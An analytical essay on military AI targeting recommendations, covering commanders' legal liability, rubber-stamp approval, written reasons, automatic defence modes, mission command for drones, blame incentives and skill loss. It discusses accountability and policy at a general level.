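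Criminal guilt requires more than a bad decision. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must generally show that the attacker intended to hit civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly believed the house was empty had neither that intent nor that knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, the warning the commander dismissed becomes the prosecution's best evidence, because it proves that the commander knew of the risk. American military law can also punish negligence as dereliction of duty, even without intent.

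A case with human advisers suggests how this may work in practice. In September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. An informant had told his staff that only insurgents were there. The American pilots offered to fly low over the site first, which would have scattered the crowd, but Klein declined. The bombs killed around 100 people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they concluded that he had believed the informant. Critics objected that a low pass was an obvious precaution. An AI warning that civilians were present would have been harder to explain away than the pilots' offer.

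### A commander follows a recommendation despite doubts and is wrong

Suppose the system rates a warehouse as 92 percent likely to be an ammunition store and recommends a strike. The commander notices laundry on the roof and feels uneasy, but approves the strike on the building, where a displaced family is living.

The legal test here is what a reasonable commander would have done given both the recommendation and the laundry. If laundry is ten times as likely on a building where civilians live as on an ammunition store, and the system did not take it into account, Bayes' rule reduces the 92 percent to about 53 percent. Few reasonable commanders would strike on those odds without looking again. If the system had already counted the laundry, its 92 percent might need no adjustment, so the commander needed to find out whether it had.

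The protocol adds that people, and buildings normally used for civilian purposes, count as civilian in case of doubt. States differ about how much doubt triggers this rule. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that doubt about a person must be substantial and must remain after the commander has assessed the information. On that view, laundry that nobody could explain might be enough to trigger the rule, but a passing unease would not.

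The bigger dispute is over how far a commander may rely on the system. Some lawyers would treat a tested system like an experienced intelligence officer, whom a commander may reasonably believe without repeating the work. Others reply that a commander can question an officer about details such as the laundry, and that accepting a score nobody can explain does not satisfy the duty to verify. The argument for reliance is strong when the army has tested the system on similar buildings and the commander knows the results, but weak when the doubt comes from something the system was never built to detect.

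The commander who doubted may also be in more legal danger than one who never looked at the roof, because where recklessness is enough to convict, awareness of a risk counts against the accused. An officer who understands this has a reason not to write doubts down, or not to look very hard. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that it was deliberate.

It is also possible that nobody is guilty. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates, but this does not cover software, which cannot commit crimes. If an old database entry, a weak test and a hurried approval each contributed a little, as apparently happened at Minab, perhaps no individual was reckless. Some scholars call this a responsibility gap. Others think it is an old problem, since large staffs have always spread mistakes among many people. The state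 remains responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation, but that does not discipline any individual. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the accountability concerns.

### The commander always decides

The best argument for leaving every decision with the commander is that someone must be able to answer for a decision to kill. A court can try a commander and a superior can dismiss one, but neither sanction would work on a machine. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so a program can't be part of it. The commander also has to decide how much each possible outcome matters.

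Human approval can, however, become a formality. An officer who receives 240 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has three minutes for each, with no breaks. If the officer approves 98 percent of them, it could be because the officer reviews them carefully and the system is right 98 percent of the time, or because the officer clicks "approve" on nearly everything and rejects a few at random.

Defenders of human control can reply that a headquarters can test whether an officer is reviewing targets or merely approving them. It could slip 20 targets it knows are wrong into the officer's queue, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from acting on them, and count how many the officer rejects. Rejecting 18 of them, rather than two, would show that the officer is reviewing. The headquarters could then cap the number of approvals per hour. That would slow the campaign, so this defense works only for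 an army willing to strike fewer targets.

A commander with the final say may do worse than the system alone, as people often did in the experiments on human-AI combinations. Preventing a few disasters could outweigh that loss, but nobody has shown how often commanders prevent them.

### The commander decides and gives reasons

A second approach keeps the commander's authority but requires a short written reason for each choice, such as "Overrode warning; scouts saw village empty at 19:40." Writing this takes ten seconds. It gives investigators a claim to test, and it makes commanders notice when they have no reason for a choice.

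Commanders must give a reason when they accept the system's recommendation as well as when they override it. If only overrides need a reason, accepting is less work, and a tired commander will accept. The Senate draft would require records of the system's logic but, as reported, not of the commander's reasoning.

Critics expect commanders' written reasons to become boilerplate, with every acceptance of the system's advice reading "consistent with intelligence". Officers may also write reasons to satisfy a later inquiry rather than to help them decide. An army could limit both problems by requiring reasons only when the commander and the system disagree or when civilians are at risk, and by having someone from outside the unit read a random sample. Requiring written reasons seems best suited to planning, where a staff has hours. There is little evidence of how it works in a headquarters under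 pressure, so the case for it still rests mostly on argument.

### The machine acts alone within limits

Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. A sea-skimming missile that crosses the radar horizon 25 kilometers from a ship will reach it in 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 meters per second. If a crew needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, it can deal with one of the faster missiles but will lose the ship to a second arriving at the same time. Navies have therefore long had defensive guns and missiles with automatic modes. Directive 3000.09 exempts many such systems from senior review if a person supervises them, they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack, and they fire at objects rather than people.

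The commander still decides when to switch the automatic mode on and what limits to set. These might include a sector of sky, a minimum speed, a closing course and a time after which the system reverts to manual.

The Patriot losses of 2003 are the obvious objection to automatic defense. Its supporters can point out that human approval did not save the Tornado, and that narrower rules for recognizing a missile, or a protected corridor for returning aircraft, might have. But they then concede that automatic defense depends on choosing the limits well, and people choose those limits before they know what the system will encounter.

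The argument from speed also does not apply to most other targets. Speed and course, which help a great deal in identifying a missile, are almost no help in judging whether a man beside a road is a fighter. Most attacks on people or buildings, unlike the defense of a ship, can also wait a few minutes for someone to look again.

### How blame shapes the choice

Whatever the formal rule, officers also consider what will happen to them. Suppose an officer disagrees with a system, and either wrong choice would do 10 points of harm to the mission. The officer should override if the system is more likely wrong than right. Now add the blame that the officer expects for each kind of mistake, on the same scale. An officer who wants to keep the total low will override only if

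P(system is wrong) > (harm + blame for a wrong override) / (total harm and blame of both mistakes)

| Blame for wrongly overriding | Blame for wrongly following | How sure the officer must be that the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 75% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 0 | 20 | 25% |

In the second row, an officer who is 70 percent sure that the system is wrong will follow it anyway. No one has ordered the officer to obey the system, and the policy may require human judgment, but the effect is the same as that of a rule giving the system the benefit of the doubt.

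There is good reason to fear this pattern. An override has one officer's name on it, while the blame for following the AI spreads across the vendor, the testers and the staff. A 2021 experiment in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* points the same way. Members of the public, acting as jurors, judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, the jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. Military boards may judge differently from juries, and a scandal over an AI-assisted strike could reverse the pattern, as in the table's last row.

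Blaming an officer equally for either mistake can distort the decision. Suppose wrongly following the system would kill civilians, counted as 50 points of harm, and wrongly overriding it would let a truck escape, counted as 10. The officer should override if there is at least a 17 percent chance that the system is wrong. Adding 20 points of blame to each mistake raises that threshold to 30 percent, because the same penalty is larger relative to the smaller harm. To avoid this distortion, blame would have to be proportional to the harm.

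A simpler remedy is to judge the decision instead of the outcome, as in the reasonable commander test. An officer who overrides the system whenever it is 70 percent likely to be wrong will still be mistaken three times in ten. If the service punishes every one of those mistakes, officers will soon stop overriding the system.

### Mission command for machines

Armies already delegate decisions to people who may read the situation differently from their superiors. Under mission command, a superior sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk in advance, and subordinates decide how to act. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating autonomous systems similarly. They consider "meaningful human control" too restrictive because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every step. They use Australian doctrine, in which a commander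 has responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises them by deciding and leading. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders. A commander could therefore give up some control of a machine and remain accountable for it.

The practical case depends on the number of drones and the people needed to operate them. According to CSIS, a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. The United States is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the United States fields that many drones, officers will not be able to steer each one.

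At the bridge, the battalion commander might order a group of drones to stop armored vehicles from reaching the far bank before 06:00. The drones may strike only vehicles on the northern road, may not strike within 300 meters of the village, and must return if they lose contact for 20 minutes. If refugees start using the northern road at 04:00, a lieutenant would see that the commander never meant to permit strikes among them, but a drone might continue because its strikes would still be within the order's limits.

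Mission command depends on subordinates who notice this. Hepworth and colleagues compared its principles, such as trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, with what machines can do, and judged that machines can follow several of them in some contexts but not others. A partial remedy could be to let the machine hold fire, turn back or ask on its own, but never add a type of target or widen its area. That would work for the drones on the road but would be dangerous in missile defense, where a ship can be sunk if the machine holds fire.

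Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, goes further and wants AI agents organized as subordinates under human commanders. He accepts that assigning an agent to a post, unlike assigning a soldier, does not make it answerable, so the commander must own all the authority and risk. His experience comes from a hobby project, a set of agents in his basement that find underpriced computer hardware. The project shows that agents can follow a stated intent for long periods, but none of them faced an enemy or could kill anyone.

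He would base trust on each agent's record at particular tasks, and his example shows why a general reputation is not enough. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics problem in all six attempts, then failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander who has seen a captain run a difficult river crossing can safely assume that the captain can read a map. Commanders cannot assume the same of an AI agent, so they would have to test far more before delegating.

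### Loss of skill

Each of these arrangements relies on officers who can tell when a system is wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's fear that deference will deprive commanders of practice has some support from medicine. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22 percent of those they later performed without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, but it shows that a decline could appear within months among experienced doctors.

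Officers may be more at risk of losing their skills than doctors because they get less practice to begin with. If a battalion staff makes 40 estimates of enemy intentions in a year of exercises and a system drafts 36 of them, the officers draft only four themselves. The legal standard, which is what a reasonable commander would have done, could weaken too. If nobody in the army can still make an estimate without the system, following it will look reasonable almost by definition.

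An army need not preserve every skill that software replaces, but it is hard to know which ones it will need again. The U.S. Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the 1990s, when satellites had made it seem pointless, and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack the satellites. There is a stronger case for preserving the ability to judge an enemy's intentions, because a commander needs it to check the AI system even when the system is working.

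Armies could protect the skill by running some exercises with the system switched off and by having officers make their own estimate before they see the machine's. The same software could also give officers more practice. An officer who now commands in a few large exercises over a career could fight hundreds of simulated battles against an AI opponent and learn after each one what the enemy had intended, although the quality of the simulated enemy would limit what the officer learned.
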